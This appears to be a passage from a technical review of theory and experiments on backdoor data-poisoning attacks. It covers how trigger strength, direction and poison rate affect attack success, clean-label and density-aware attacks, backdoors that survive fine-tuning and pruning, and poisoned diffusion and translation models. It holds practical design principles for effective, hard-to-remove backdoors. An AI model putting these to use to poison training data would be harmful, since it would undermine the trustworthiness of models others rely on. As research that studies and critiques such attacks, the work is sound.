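### How good the bounds are

Wang and colleagues test their theory on two Gaussian classes in the plane. The target class is centred at (3, 0) and the other at (−3, 0), with variance 3 along the horizontal axis and 1/2 along the vertical. They set ρ = 0.2.

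For a vertical trigger of length 5, across the line between the class means, a quarter of the length is 1.25, or 1.77 standard deviations, which gives h = 0.077. Without r_M, the upper bound is 0.096 for clean inputs and 0.39 for triggered ones. By numerical integration, the true values of b_P and b_Q are about 0.00008 and 0.0003, so the bounds are about 1,200 times too large. The lower bound for clean inputs is below 10⁻¹², which is too small to be useful. Wang and colleagues call their bounds "tight", which can be true only of the rates of growth.

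The bounds are loose mostly because h uses only a quarter of the trigger length. The proof halves the distance to the overlap to allow for class means that differ along the trigger. With a vertical trigger, the class means don't differ in that direction, so h can use half the trigger length, and the bounds fall to 0.0005 and 0.002. The Hellinger bounds are almost the same.

The theorem can fail to apply when the trigger points along the line between the means. A trigger pointing from the target class towards the other class would need a length of at least 24 to meet the theorem's condition, and the experiment only goes up to 5. A trigger pointing the opposite way meets the condition, but the bound on r_Q is then 2.4, which is uninformative because an average error cannot exceed 1.

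The calculated errors of the best possible classifier, trained on unlimited data from M, show what happens in each direction for a trigger of length 5.

| Direction of trigger | Error on clean inputs | Error on all triggered inputs | Error on triggered inputs from the non-target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the non-target class | 5.9% | 49% | 16% |
| Across the line between the means | 4.2% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
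| Towards the target class | 4.3% | 4.9% | 9.8% |

Without poisoning, the clean error would be 4.2%. The 49% error comes mostly from inputs that already belonged to the target class. The trigger moves them almost on top of the other class, so the classifier mislabels 82% of them. The usual attack success rate, which excludes target-class inputs, would be 84%.

Wang and colleagues trained a kernel smoother on 100 examples and tested it on 1,000. They repeated the experiment 20 times for triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles. The error on triggered inputs was lowest for the vertical trigger, as in the table. The error on clean inputs was fairly steady, though higher when the trigger pointed towards the non-target class.

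They also report that both errors fall as the trigger gets longer, but for the best possible classifier this isn't true for every trigger direction. When the trigger points towards the non-target class, lengthening it from 3 to 5 raises that classifier's error on triggered inputs from 43% to 49%, because the longer trigger moves target-class inputs closer to the centre of the non-target class.

### The best direction and the length it needs

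For a given length, h is smallest when the trigger points in the direction where the clean data vary least, since the tails are thinnest there. For Gaussian classes with a common covariance, Wang and colleagues conclude that this is the attacker's best direction. It is also the direction that maximises the Mahalanobis length m, and hence the separation, for a fixed Wasserstein distance. (Their proof says to minimise ηᵀΣ⁻¹η, which is m², where it should say maximise.)

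The theorem is slightly stronger than its proof supports. The proof finds the direction that minimises a bound on the error, but that direction need not minimise the error itself. For example, suppose the classes differ along the least-variance direction and the attacker picks η = μ₁ − μ₀. Triggered inputs from the target class then have the same distribution as clean inputs from the other class, so no model can separate them. A trigger much longer than the gap between the classes avoids this problem.

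How long the trigger must be depends on the size of the training set. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's errors, on both clean and triggered inputs, are at most a constant multiple of the error of a model trained on clean data. That clean error shrinks as the training set grows, for example like n^(−γ) for n examples. If the trigger's length is fixed, the error from overlap between clean and triggered data does not shrink with n, so the poisoned model stops improving while the clean model continues to improve, and the attack eventually fails by this definition.

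Let σ² be the smallest variance. For squared loss, Wang and colleagues find that the attack succeeds if ‖η‖² is at least 32γσ²·ln n and fails if it is below about 2γσ²·ln n, so the attacker has to lengthen the trigger like √(ln n) as n grows. For a trigger perpendicular to the line between the class means, a direct calculation gives a threshold near 8γσ²·ln n, because the overlap error shrinks roughly like 1 − H², which is exp(−m²/8) for Gaussians.

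Going from 50,000 training examples to 5 million requires a trigger only 19% longer. The result assumes that the poison rate ρ stays fixed as the number of examples n grows. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when ρ shrinks towards zero, and conjecture that it depends on the learning algorithm.

The definition of success is also lenient. The error rate given for a common kind of learner is n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images, that factor is still 0.99 after 50,000 examples. Matching a clean model that learns this slowly would be a weak result, and real networks do far better.

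### When any length will do

If clean data have no variance in some direction, h is zero for any trigger in that direction, however short. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed, with W(P,Q) near 0 and H(P,Q) = 1. They use this to explain attacks that people cannot see, since high-dimensional data such as images often lie near a lower-dimensional set.

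Without overlap, the bounds reduce to r_P ≤ r_M/(1−ρ) and r_Q ≤ r_M/ρ. For a fixed ρ, both bounds then depend only on r_M, the learner's error on the poisoned data. Wang and colleagues assume that r_M shrinks at the same rate as a clean model's error on clean data, since the clean and poisoned problems usually belong to the same class of smooth functions.

This assumption matters most when the trigger is short. The ideal prediction f_M has to drop from f_P(x) to 0 between x and x + η, so its slope must reach at least f_P(x)/‖η‖. A trigger of length 0.01 may require a slope of 100. The rate may stay the same, but the constant in front of it changes, and a learner that smooths over distances greater than 0.01 will miss the trigger entirely. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for each fixed trigger length once there is enough data, but the amount needed can grow without limit as the trigger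 shrinks.

Manoj and Blum prove a related limit for linear classifiers. Suppose the clean classes are separable with margin γ, the trigger has length at most γ, and the learner may use only weight vectors of length at most 1/γ. Adding the trigger then changes the classifier's score by at most 1, but fitting both the clean and the poisoned labels with the required margin would take a change of 2. Given enough clean and poisoned examples, the learner therefore cannot fit the training set, which is a sign that something is wrong with the data.

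### Patches of increasing brightness

Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of a patch on real images, at a poison rate of 5%. The patch overwrites the bottom right corner with a single value between 0 and 255. It covers 2 by 2 pixels on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 3 by 3 on CIFAR-10. The results for a standard image network, a ResNet, were:

| Patch value | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success |
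|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Like the corner pixel of Gu and colleagues, the MNIST patch separates the two distributions almost completely at every value in the table. Only the Wasserstein distance between them changes, from about 0.008 at value 1 to 0.24 at value 30. Separation is not all that matters, because the attack's results differ between rows. The faintest patch succeeds 72% of the time and lowers clean accuracy by 17 points.

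Overlap alone cannot explain that loss in clean accuracy. Poisoning 5% of the data can raise the clean error of the best classifier for M by at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 points, whatever the trigger. The rest must come from the learner, which did worse on the poisoned data than the theory assumes. The experiment supports the claim that stronger triggers work better, but for a reason the bounds do not cover.

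The CIFAR-10 columns are harder to interpret. Pixels in CIFAR-10 average about 120 on this scale, so overwriting them with 1 changes a typical image more than overwriting them with 30. Patch value therefore doesn't measure trigger length in these columns, unless the researchers added the patch to the image instead of replacing pixels.

A further MNIST test used a patch value of 5 and varied the poison rate ρ. Attack success was 41% at ρ = 0.1%, 92% at 1% and 98% at 5%. Clean accuracy stayed at 98% up to ρ = 50% and fell to 42% at 99%. This matches the bounds, where a small ρ hurts predictions on triggered data and a ρ close to 1 hurts predictions on clean data.

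A test of the least-variance result on CIFAR-10 compared four attacks by dividing the change each trigger made in each dimension of the data by that dimension's standard deviation. The warping attack and two adaptive attacks, one with patches and one with blending, showed larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than the *BadNets* patch did. This is weak evidence because dividing by a small standard deviation makes a change look large, so a trigger that altered every dimension equally would show the same pattern.

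### Generative models

The argument also applies to models that generate outputs instead of choosing a label. Wang and colleagues prove that if clean inputs never vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction can make the model produce any distribution of outputs the attacker wants, again assuming the learner performs well on the poisoned data.

One experiment tested this on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model took a digit's class as input and produced an image of that digit. The experiment added an eleventh class, "10", whose target images were sevens with a square patch in the corner. The mean squared error between generated and intended images was below 0.01 for both the new class and the original ones. But the trigger here is an input that never occurs in clean data, so the separation is complete by construction and the model only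 has to learn one more class.

They also poisoned a translation model with the trigger word "Brunson". When a sentence contained the word, more than 96% of translations included the attacker's chosen output, while BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, fell by 0.3%. A rare word is well separated from ordinary text in much the same way. Neither experiment varied the separation, so the results show that separated triggers can work in generative models, but not that they work because of the separation.

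### When the labels stay correct

The upper bound on r_Q requires the training data to include triggered inputs of every class, labeled as the target class. A clean-label attack breaks that condition because it puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method extends to such attacks, and it does for clean inputs. But if the trigger separates the data completely, the training set contains nothing that resembles a triggered image of another class. f_M is then undefined for those images, and the model could follow either the trigger or the rest of the image. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, a plain patch with correct labels mostly failed for a similar reason.

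Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, supply the missing conditions. Let a be the share of target-class examples that the attacker poisons, so that ρ = a/10 with ten equally common classes. For clean inputs, they prove that with high probability

clean error ≤ ((4−2a)/(1−a))·(error on the poisoned training set) + a term of order 1/√n,

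for networks of fixed size and a fixed a. The multiplier is 4 when a is close to 0 and 6 when a is 0.5. No property of the trigger appears in the bound, although a trigger that makes the training set harder to fit would raise the training error.

Their bound for triggered inputs contains the training loss divided by a, much as that of Wang and colleagues contains r_M/ρ. It is small only if the trigger meets three conditions:

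- A network trained on clean data no longer recognises target-class images once they carry the trigger.
- The trigger looks much the same on images of different classes. A constant trigger meets this condition exactly.
- The trigger works as a shortcut. The difference between the poisoned network's output and the clean network's output is about the same for the trigger alone as for an image carrying it.

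Together these conditions force the model to associate the target label with the trigger and apply that association to other classes. They concern what networks compute from the trigger rather than the distance between P and Q. Separation ensures that a model can treat triggered inputs differently, but when the labels are correct, the attacker must also ensure that training leads the model to do so.

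## Triggers chosen by their effect on a distance

Yang and colleagues designed the trigger for *Checkerboard*, a clean-label attack, to maximise its separation from clean data. Three other recent attacks were also designed to change a particular distance. Each is a kind of experiment on the theory, though often something else changed along with the distance.

### The most separated trigger within a pixel limit

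The measure of separation is the one described earlier, the squared difference in means over the sum of the variances, along the best projection w. For a constant trigger η, the means differ by w·η and both variances equal wᵀΣw, so the ratio is

(w·η)² / (2wᵀΣw).

To find the best direction, we substitute v = Σ^(1/2)w and u = Σ^(−1/2)η, which turns the ratio into (v·u)²/(2‖v‖²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖u‖²/2, with equality when v is parallel to u. Since ‖u‖² = ηᵀΣ⁻¹η = m², the largest ratio is m²/2. The most separated trigger is therefore the one with the greatest Mahalanobis length m.

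On CIFAR-10 the attacker may change each colour value by at most 10/255. Within that limit, a trigger that maximizes m changes every value by the full amount. All such triggers have the same length, (10/255)·√3072, or about 2.17, so they produce the same Wasserstein distance between clean and triggered data, apart from a small loss where values hit the top or bottom of the scale. The attacker then chooses only the trigger's direction, which should be one in which clean images vary little.

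Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so a pattern that alternates from each pixel to the next is rare in clean data. Yang and colleagues derive this pattern without images by replacing Σ⁻¹ with a simple model that scores a grey pattern by the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A checkerboard maximises all of those differences at once.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Checkerboard success | Best rival under the same pixel limit | Clean accuracy, with and without poison |
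|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 of 50,000 | 95.7% | 10.2% | 94.6%, 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 of 50,000 | 96.4% | 11.4% | 76.7%, 76.8% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 of 162,770 | 100% | 47.8% | 79.2%, 79.5% |
| IN-100 (part of ImageNet) | 520 of 129,395 | 83.8% | 57.7% | 69.9%, 70.3% |

Of the attacks compared with Checkerboard, the one that Yu and colleagues derived from their bound did best on CIFAR-10 and CelebA-8. On IN-100, an attack that edits the content of images without a pixel limit did better than Checkerboard, at 93.4%. Models trained without poison gave the target label to at most 5.2% of images with the checkerboard, so the poisoned models learned the trigger.

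Checkerboard's large lead depends on there being few poisoned images. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and each rival attack at its published settings, five of the nine rivals passed 90%, while a stronger version of Checkerboard reached 100%.

### Eight patterns of nearly equal size

Comparing Checkerboard with rival attacks doesn't isolate the effect of the distance, because the attacks differ in too many other ways. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues isolated it better by comparing eight patterns on CIFAR-10 with the same pixel limit and the same number of poisoned images.

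| Pattern | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random values in every pixel and colour | 0.6% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.2% |
| Largest m found by numerical search, any colours | 10.2% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.0% |
| Largest m found by numerical search, grey only | 93.5% |
| Pixel checkerboard | 95.7% |

All the patterns except the first have a length of about 2.17, so the Wasserstein distance between clean and triggered data is about the same for each of them. Their success rates still range from 4% to 96%.

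Mahalanobis length predicts success better, but only among some patterns. Yang and colleagues estimated Σ from all 50,000 training images and ran two searches for the pattern with the largest m, one restricted to grey patterns and one that let colours vary independently. The maximum without the restriction must be at least as large as the maximum with it, yet the unrestricted pattern succeeded 10.2% of the time and the grey one 93.5%. Each search finds a local maximum, which may not be the true one. They suggest that unusual colour combinations, though statistically distinctive, may not give networks a stable cue. If so, the best trigger is the most separated of those that a network readily learns.

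Their simplified score also leaves much of the variation in success rates unexplained. In stripes, blocks and random light and dark pixels, roughly half of the neighbouring pairs differ, so these patterns all score about half as much as the checkerboard, yet their success rates range from 4% to 84%. The true values of m might explain some of that spread, but Yang and colleagues don't report them.

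The attack's success also depends on the network. With the same trigger and 20 poisoned images, it succeeded 98.8% of the time on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 35.8% of the time on a small vision transformer. The clean and triggered distributions were the same for both, so no distance between them can explain the difference.

If clean images barely use a direction, a defender can discard it with little loss of clean accuracy. Strong blurring cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to under 1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.1%. A coarser pattern survives blurring better, but it is less effective for the same amount of poison, as the 2-by-2 blocks show.

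### Moving triggered images to where clean data are rare

In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) replace the constant trigger with a small change that a network computes separately for each image. The attacker relabels the poisoned images as the target class. The aim is to place triggered images where clean images are rare.

Their argument extends the earlier two-class reasoning about the best predictor for the poisoned mixture to any number of classes. Let c(x) be the probability that a clean input x belongs to the target class, and let w(x) be, as before, the probability that a training input at x carries the trigger. The best predictor gives the target class probability

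c(x) + w(x)(1 − c(x)).

The attacker wants two averages to be small. On clean inputs, the predictor should add little to the target probability, so E_P[w(1−c)] should be small. On triggered inputs, the target probability should be close to 1, so E_Q[(1−w)(1−c)] should be small. Substituting the earlier formula for w turns the first average into ρI and the second into (1−ρ)I, where

I = ∫ (1−c)·pq / ((1−ρ)p + ρq).

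Wang, Li and Wong give the two averages separate weights. In the ideal case with a fixed poison rate, both averages are multiples of the same integral I, so the attacker does not have to trade one against the other. The inequality used earlier for two classes also gives I ≤ (1−H²)/(2√(ρ(1−ρ))), so pushing the Hellinger distance towards 1 achieves both goals.

But a small I can also come from the factor 1−c, which vanishes where clean images already belong to the target class. The attacker can therefore make I small by making triggered images resemble that class to a classifier. Those images would fool an unpoisoned model too, so they are adversarial examples and not evidence of a backdoor. In practice, Wang, Li and Wong include a small term in their objective that rewards this resemblance, to stabilise the optimisation.

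### Survival after fine-tuning and pruning

Before any defence, the attack's success rate was between 97.8% and 100% across four datasets and three poison rates. On CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning, its model's clean accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 89.8% to 92.0% for models poisoned by six other attacks.

The more striking result comes after a defender fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean images. The table shows results at 1% poisoning for FST, the strongest of three fine-tuning methods in the study.

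| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Best of six other attacks after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 96.7% | 0.2% | 98.9%, 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 79.4% | 8.6% | 90.6%, 87.1% |
| German traffic signs | 99.5% | 40.2% | 0.4% | 94.2%, 95.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.9% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 84.8%, 79.5% |

The density-aware attack's lead is smaller against the other two methods on traffic signs, and at 5% poisoning it falls behind an older attack called SSBA. SSBA kept success rates of 90% and 88%, compared with 75% and 69% for the density-aware attack.

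Pruning, which deletes neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, did no better on CIFAR-10. One method identified almost no neurons to remove. Another left the attack's success rate near 100% until it had removed almost all of the 512 filters, and by then clean accuracy had collapsed.

Wang, Li and Wong attribute the backdoor's survival to where the triggered images lie. Fine-tuning on clean data corrects a model only where there are clean data, so it should leave distant regions unchanged. That reasoning is plausible, but it also implies that the *BadNets* backdoor should survive. Tang and colleagues found that the *BadNets* patch also puts images almost entirely outside the clean data, yet fine-tuning reduced its success on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0.0%. Wang, Li and Wong argue that survival depends on the position of triggered data in the network's representations, but they estimate the densities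 of the images themselves.

Adversarial examples could explain part of the survival, since fine-tuning on ordinary clean images doesn't usually remove a model's weakness to them. On traffic signs, the success rate after FST was higher at 0.5% poisoning (71%) than at 5% (52%), which would be surprising if the poison were responsible. Replacing the moderately sized clean classifier used to design the triggers with a very small one left the initial success rate above 99% but cut survival under one type of fine-tuning from 79% to 13%.

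Other results suggest that the attack's success comes from the poison. On CIFAR-10, its success rate after FST fell from 88% to 60% as the poison rate fell from 5% to 0.5%. The cleaning method SampDetox cut the success rate to 17%. If SampDetox removed the poison before training, as Wang, Li and Wong describe, most of the attack depends on the poison. But Feng and colleagues class it as a method that cleans inputs at test time, so the drop could equally come from erasing an adversarial change.

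The simplest check would be to apply the triggers to a model trained without poisoned data, as Yang and colleagues did with their own triggers. Wang, Li and Wong report neither this test nor a version of the attack without the density terms, so their results are consistent with the density argument but do not test it.

### Matching the images whose labels changed

In the clean-image attack of Xu and colleagues, the attacker relabels training images that share some natural feature, then adds that feature to test images. The attack needs the distribution of the relabeled images, R, to be close to that of the test images with the added feature, Q.

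If δ is the model's error on R, meaning how often it fails to give the target label, the bound given earlier is

attack success rate ≥ 1 − δ − TV(Q,R).

This holds for any trained model, but δ is the error on new images drawn from R, so a network that only memorised the relabelled training images could still have a large δ.

δ is small only if the relabelled images are easy to tell from those that keep their labels. Xu and colleagues therefore train their image generator to make images with the feature easy to distinguish from images without it. They also train it to keep the generated images realistic, which should bring Q closer to R.

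In the ideal case, Q equals R, and R consists of all the clean images outside the target class that have the feature. If these make up a share a of the clean images outside that class, the TV between Q and all the clean images outside the class is 1 − a, or 0.99 if a is 1%. So triggered images can be separated from nearly all clean images, even though they are distributed like the clean images that have the feature. But the model will misclassify clean test images that happen to have the feature, which is why Xu and colleagues keep a small.

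They tested both goals on CIFAR-10 by removing each in turn.

| Version | Success, 1% relabelled | Success, 0.5% relabelled | Success, 0.1% relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Without the separation goal | 42.9% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Without the realism goal | 9.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% |

Both goals matter, but the experiment isn't a clean test of the bound. A success rate of 9% implies that δ and TV(Q,R) sum to at least 0.91, but the experiment doesn't show which of them grew. Removing the realism goal changes both which images the attacker relabels and how the test images look. For the version without the separation goal, Xu and colleagues relabelled the darkest images, which changed the feature as well. They did not measure TV in any version.

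### Triggers that were never in the training data

Feng and colleagues poison the training data with one trigger and attack with a family of others. Their condition for success uses distances between representations in the victim's network. Let μ be the average representation of images with the training trigger, and let γ be the margin by which the target class outscores every other class at μ. For images with a new trigger, let a be the distance from μ to their average representation, and let r be the radius around that average that contains all but a share s of their representations.

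Suppose that every class score is L-Lipschitz. If the representation moves a distance t from μ, the target's score can fall by at most Lt and a rival's can rise by at most Lt, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Lt. All but a share s of the new triggered images lie within a + r of μ. Therefore, if

2L(a + r) < γ,

the new trigger succeeds at least a share 1 − s of the time. The pixels of the two triggers need not be alike.

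Across five datasets, five networks and three poison rates, the unfamiliar triggers succeeded at least 90% of the time on average. Their success rate was never more than 5.4 points below the training trigger's. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points in the default CIFAR-10 setting and by up to 5.3 points elsewhere.

To see whether matching representations was the reason, Feng and colleagues drew new triggers in several ways and tried them on CIFAR-10.

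| Triggers at test time | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The training trigger | 99.5% |
| Generated to match its representations | 97.1% |
| Random, keeping only those with similar representations | 93.5% |
| Evenly spread, no selection | 91.4% |
| Random, no selection | 75.0% |
| Outside the permitted range of variation | 10.1% |

Selecting random triggers by their representations raised success by 18.5 points with the same poison in the training data, which is a fairly direct test of the distance. But evenly spread triggers did almost as well without any selection, so much of the effect may come from keeping the new triggers within a limited range around the original. Feng and colleagues also do not estimate L, so the experiment does not test the inequality. They select triggers on a substitute network and assume that the victim's network behaves similarly.

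### Far from the clean data, close to the poison

Together, these results suggest that an attack works best when triggered test inputs are far from the clean training data and close to the poisoned training data. Both can hold because they concern different pairs of distributions, but "close" cannot mean a small total variation (TV) distance between the image distributions.

Checkerboard is a counterexample. Its poisoned training images all come from the target class, while its triggered test images come from the other classes. Adding the same trigger to both groups leaves the TV between them unchanged, ignoring the clipping of pixel values. A clean model with 94% accuracy separates the groups well, so the TV is roughly 0.9. Xu and colleagues' lower bound on the success rate is then at most about 10%, while the measured rate is 95.7%.

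Making the test trigger 1.5 times as strong as the training trigger moves the test images even further from the poisoned training images, yet the attack's success rate rises to 99.8%. Xu and colleagues describe something similar in their attack, where the chosen feature is weak in the relabelled images and strong in the generated test images.

The condition of Feng and colleagues works better in such cases. It depends on how far a representation can move before the model changes its answer, much like the earlier Wasserstein bounds for a fixed model. So the overlap between distributions determines whether a model can learn the trigger without losing accuracy on clean data, while movement in the model's representations better predicts whether a different trigger will still work. Even that distance does not account for direction, and a stronger trigger may move the representation further from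 the training examples but deeper into the target class.

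## How trigger strength trades against the share of poisoned data

An attacker who can alter only a few training examples can try to compensate with a stronger trigger. Wang and colleagues' result that trigger strength must grow like √(ln n) assumes the poison rate ρ stays fixed as the training set grows. If ρ shrinks, the extra strength needed depends on the model, and for some triggers it is zero.

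### Two budget curves

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance. The attacker adds a constant trigger to some examples of the source class and relabels them as the target class. Their poison rate is the fraction of the source class that is poisoned, which is 2ρ in our notation.

Let s be half the distance between the class means, in units of the data's spread. The best possible clean accuracy is then Φ(s), or 93% for s = 1.5. The trigger has Mahalanobis length m and, measured in the same units, is at right angles to the line between the class means, so it doesn't change a clean model's predictions.

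They compare two models, both fitted by squared loss to unlimited data. The linear model gives an input the score w·x + c. The feature-learning model adds a quadratic term, (β/2)(u·x)², where u is the direction that best picks out the trigger. As ρ shrinks and m grows, the attack success rates approach

Φ(−s + ((1+2s²)/s)·ρm²/(1+ρm²)) for the linear model, and

Φ(−s + ((1+2s²)/s)·ρm⁴/(2+ρm⁴)) for the feature-learning model.

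Success therefore depends on ρm² in the linear model and on ρm⁴ in the feature-learning one. To keep the same success rate as ρ falls, the attacker must raise m in proportion to ρ^(−1/2) in the linear model and ρ^(−1/4) in the feature-learning one. These budget curves give the least strength that achieves a chosen success rate at each poison rate. If ρ falls a hundredfold, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the feature-learning one.

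For s = 1.5 and a success rate of 90%, the required values of m are:

| Poison rate ρ | Linear model | Feature learning, limiting formula | Feature learning, exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.7 | 5.0 | about 7 |
| 0.01% | 177 | 15.8 | 16.5 |

The last column uses the exact formula for the trained weights instead of the limit. At ρ = 1%, the limiting formula overstates how well the attacker does, so the true increase over this range is about 2.3 times.

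Every trigger in the table separates the source class from its triggered version almost completely. At m = 5 the total variation distance (TV) between them is already 0.99. The attacker needs a stronger trigger when poisoned examples are rare because these simple models cannot then make full use of the separation.

### Where the fourth power comes from

In the linear model, the poisoned examples shift the weights in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to ρm. The trigger shifts a test input by m in the same direction, so the input's score changes roughly in proportion to ρm × m, or ρm².

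The quadratic term depends on the squared position along u, which is about m² for triggered inputs. Training sets the term's coefficient β in proportion to ρm², so β is zero without poison. At test time, the model multiplies β by the triggered input's squared position, which changes the score in proportion to ρm⁴.

This all depends on u pointing towards the trigger. For CIFAR-10 images, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.018 with the ideal one, so a model with fixed random features behaves almost like the linear one. When Seddik and Seddik also let training choose u, with s = 1.5 and a tenth of the source class poisoned, the overlap was 0.95 at m = 4 and 0.64 at m = 16. They estimate that the fourth-power law dominates once the overlap exceeds roughly (2ρ)^(1/4), which is 0.38 at ρ = 1%.

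### Clean accuracy and the ceiling on success

Relabelling source examples as the target class makes the model slightly more likely to predict the target. Accuracy falls on the source class and rises by the same amount on the target class. Because the classes are equally common and equally spread, these effects cancel, and average clean accuracy changes only by an amount of order ρ².

Seddik and Seddik's derivation shows a first-order change in accuracy on each class, so their conclusion that the attack leaves a defender no first-order trace holds only for average accuracy. For a weak trigger at ρ = 1% and s = 1.5, accuracy falls by about 0.6 points on the source class and rises by the same amount on the target class. A defender would need a good estimate of the clean model's accuracy on each class to notice these changes.

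The success rate can't reach 1 in this model, however strong the trigger. For small ρ, its upper limit is Φ(s + 1/s), which is 98.5% for s = 1.5 and at least 97.7% for any s. Squared loss penalises scores that overshoot their target, so as the trigger grows, the average score of triggered inputs settles at the target label's value, −1. The clean examples keep the weight along the line between the classes near its original value, so ordinary variation along that line still pushes a few triggered inputs back to the source side. Both models have the same upper limit, but the feature-learning model approaches it with a weaker trigger.

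### Tests on images

Seddik and Seddik tested the curves with two classes from each of three image datasets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They estimated the means and covariance of each pair, then trained both models on 10,000 points drawn from Gaussians with those values. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. Since the points were Gaussian samples and not images, the test confirms the calculation but provides little evidence about photographs.

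They also report success rates for triggers of Euclidean length 1, 3 and 5. With 1% of the source class poisoned, so that ρ = 0.5%, the results were:

| Dataset | Success, linear model (length 1, 3, 5) | Success, feature learning (length 1, 3, 5) | Clean accuracy, linear and feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15%, 28%, 59% | 97%, 99%, 100% | 85%, 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7%, 10%, 25% | 95%, 99%, 99% | 94%, 97% |
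| CIFAR-10 | 33%, 28%, 42% | 53%, 97%, 99% | 66%, 71% |

Feature learning helps the attacker in every comparison. In the theory, the two models have the same clean accuracy, but on MNIST their clean accuracies differ by 12 points. The feature-learning model must have had some other advantage too, so the table supports the direction of the claim but is not a test of the exponent.

A further experiment compared training a neural network with its internal features nearly fixed to training it with features that could adapt. When the features could adapt, a weaker trigger was enough at every poison rate, on synthetic data and on all three image datasets.

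The trigger in these tests pointed in the direction where the data vary most. Seddik and Seddik describe such directions as requiring little effort from the attacker, but by their formula this one requires the most, since m is smallest there.

### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

So far the attacker has used the same trigger strength in training and at test time. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* fixes the test trigger and studies which training strength works best. An attacker may be free to choose the strength in training but not at test time, when the size of a sticker, for example, might be limited.

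For a linear model with squared loss, the learned weight along the trigger is proportional to

α/(B + Cα²),

where α is the trigger's training strength and B and C are positive constants that depend on the data, the poison rate and the regularisation. The weight rises to a peak at α = √(B/C) and then falls towards zero. The linear model of Seddik and Seddik leads to the same form. Its weight is nearly proportional to ρm/(1+ρm²), which peaks at m = 1/√ρ. At ρ = 1%, the best training strength is therefore 10.

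The next table gives the resulting change in a triggered input's score at ρ = 1%, as a percentage of the largest change possible when training and test strengths are equal.

| Training strength m | Test strength fixed at 10 | Test strength equal to training strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 24% | 6% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 40% | 80% |
| 40 | 24% | 94% |

When the training trigger is very strong, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples. A weaker test trigger multiplied by that weight barely moves the score. With logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, the weight is small because the poisoned examples contribute almost nothing to further training once the model classifies them correctly by a wide margin. The weight along the trigger then falls at least as fast as a multiple of (ln α)/α.

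This resolves the apparent conflict with the theory of Wang and colleagues, in which a larger trigger generally helps. They change the training and test strengths together, as in the last column, where the effect rises and then levels off. The peak appears when the test strength is fixed and only the training strength changes. If the attacker fixes the training trigger and strengthens the test trigger, the weight does not change and the score keeps moving towards the target. Chen and colleagues used that asymmetry when they trained with faint sunglasses and tested with strong ones.

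*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* reports the same peak in a ResNet-18 network trained to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. The trigger was a 2-by-2-pixel patch, the poison rate was 5%, and results were averages over 25 runs. Clean accuracy also rose with the training strength. When the trigger is weak, the poisoned examples look like ordinary images with wrong labels, and fitting them reduces the weight the model gives to the real difference between the classes. When the trigger is strong, the model can fit them through the trigger alone.

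In a linear model, that reduction matters only if training data are limited. With unlimited data, shrinking the weight on the class difference rescales the scores without changing their signs. Limited data add estimation noise to the scores, and this noise is larger relative to a smaller weight. In a CIFAR-10 example with about a third as many input dimensions as training examples, the noise made up 20% of the variance in the scores. Seddik and Seddik's theory omits this effect because it assumes unlimited data.

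### One poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that the smallest possible attack, a single poisoned example among n clean ones, can succeed.

In their theorem for linear classifiers, the poisoned example points in a random direction and has length r. If R is the greatest length of any clean training input, the attack works with high probability when

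r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here C is the importance the learner gives to fitting the data relative to keeping its weights small, and τ is an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the poisoned example and any clean one. At test time the trigger is a multiple of the poisoned example, and the theorem guarantees that every clean input carrying the trigger gets the target label.

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows R, n, C, the learning algorithm and a bound on the model's outputs, but the attacker does not need to know any individual training example. For linear regression, where the attacker wants an exact output value, the theorem also assumes that the attacker can query the trained model.

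The bound grows with n because it covers the worst case, in which all n clean examples pull the model away from the poisoned example in the same direction, each by an amount proportional to τR. Since ρ is about 1/n, the required length grows like 1/ρ, which is steeper than either budget curve. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, τ must be about 0.094 for a random direction to meet the condition with 99% probability, so the poisoned example would have to be about 4,700 times as long as the longest clean image.

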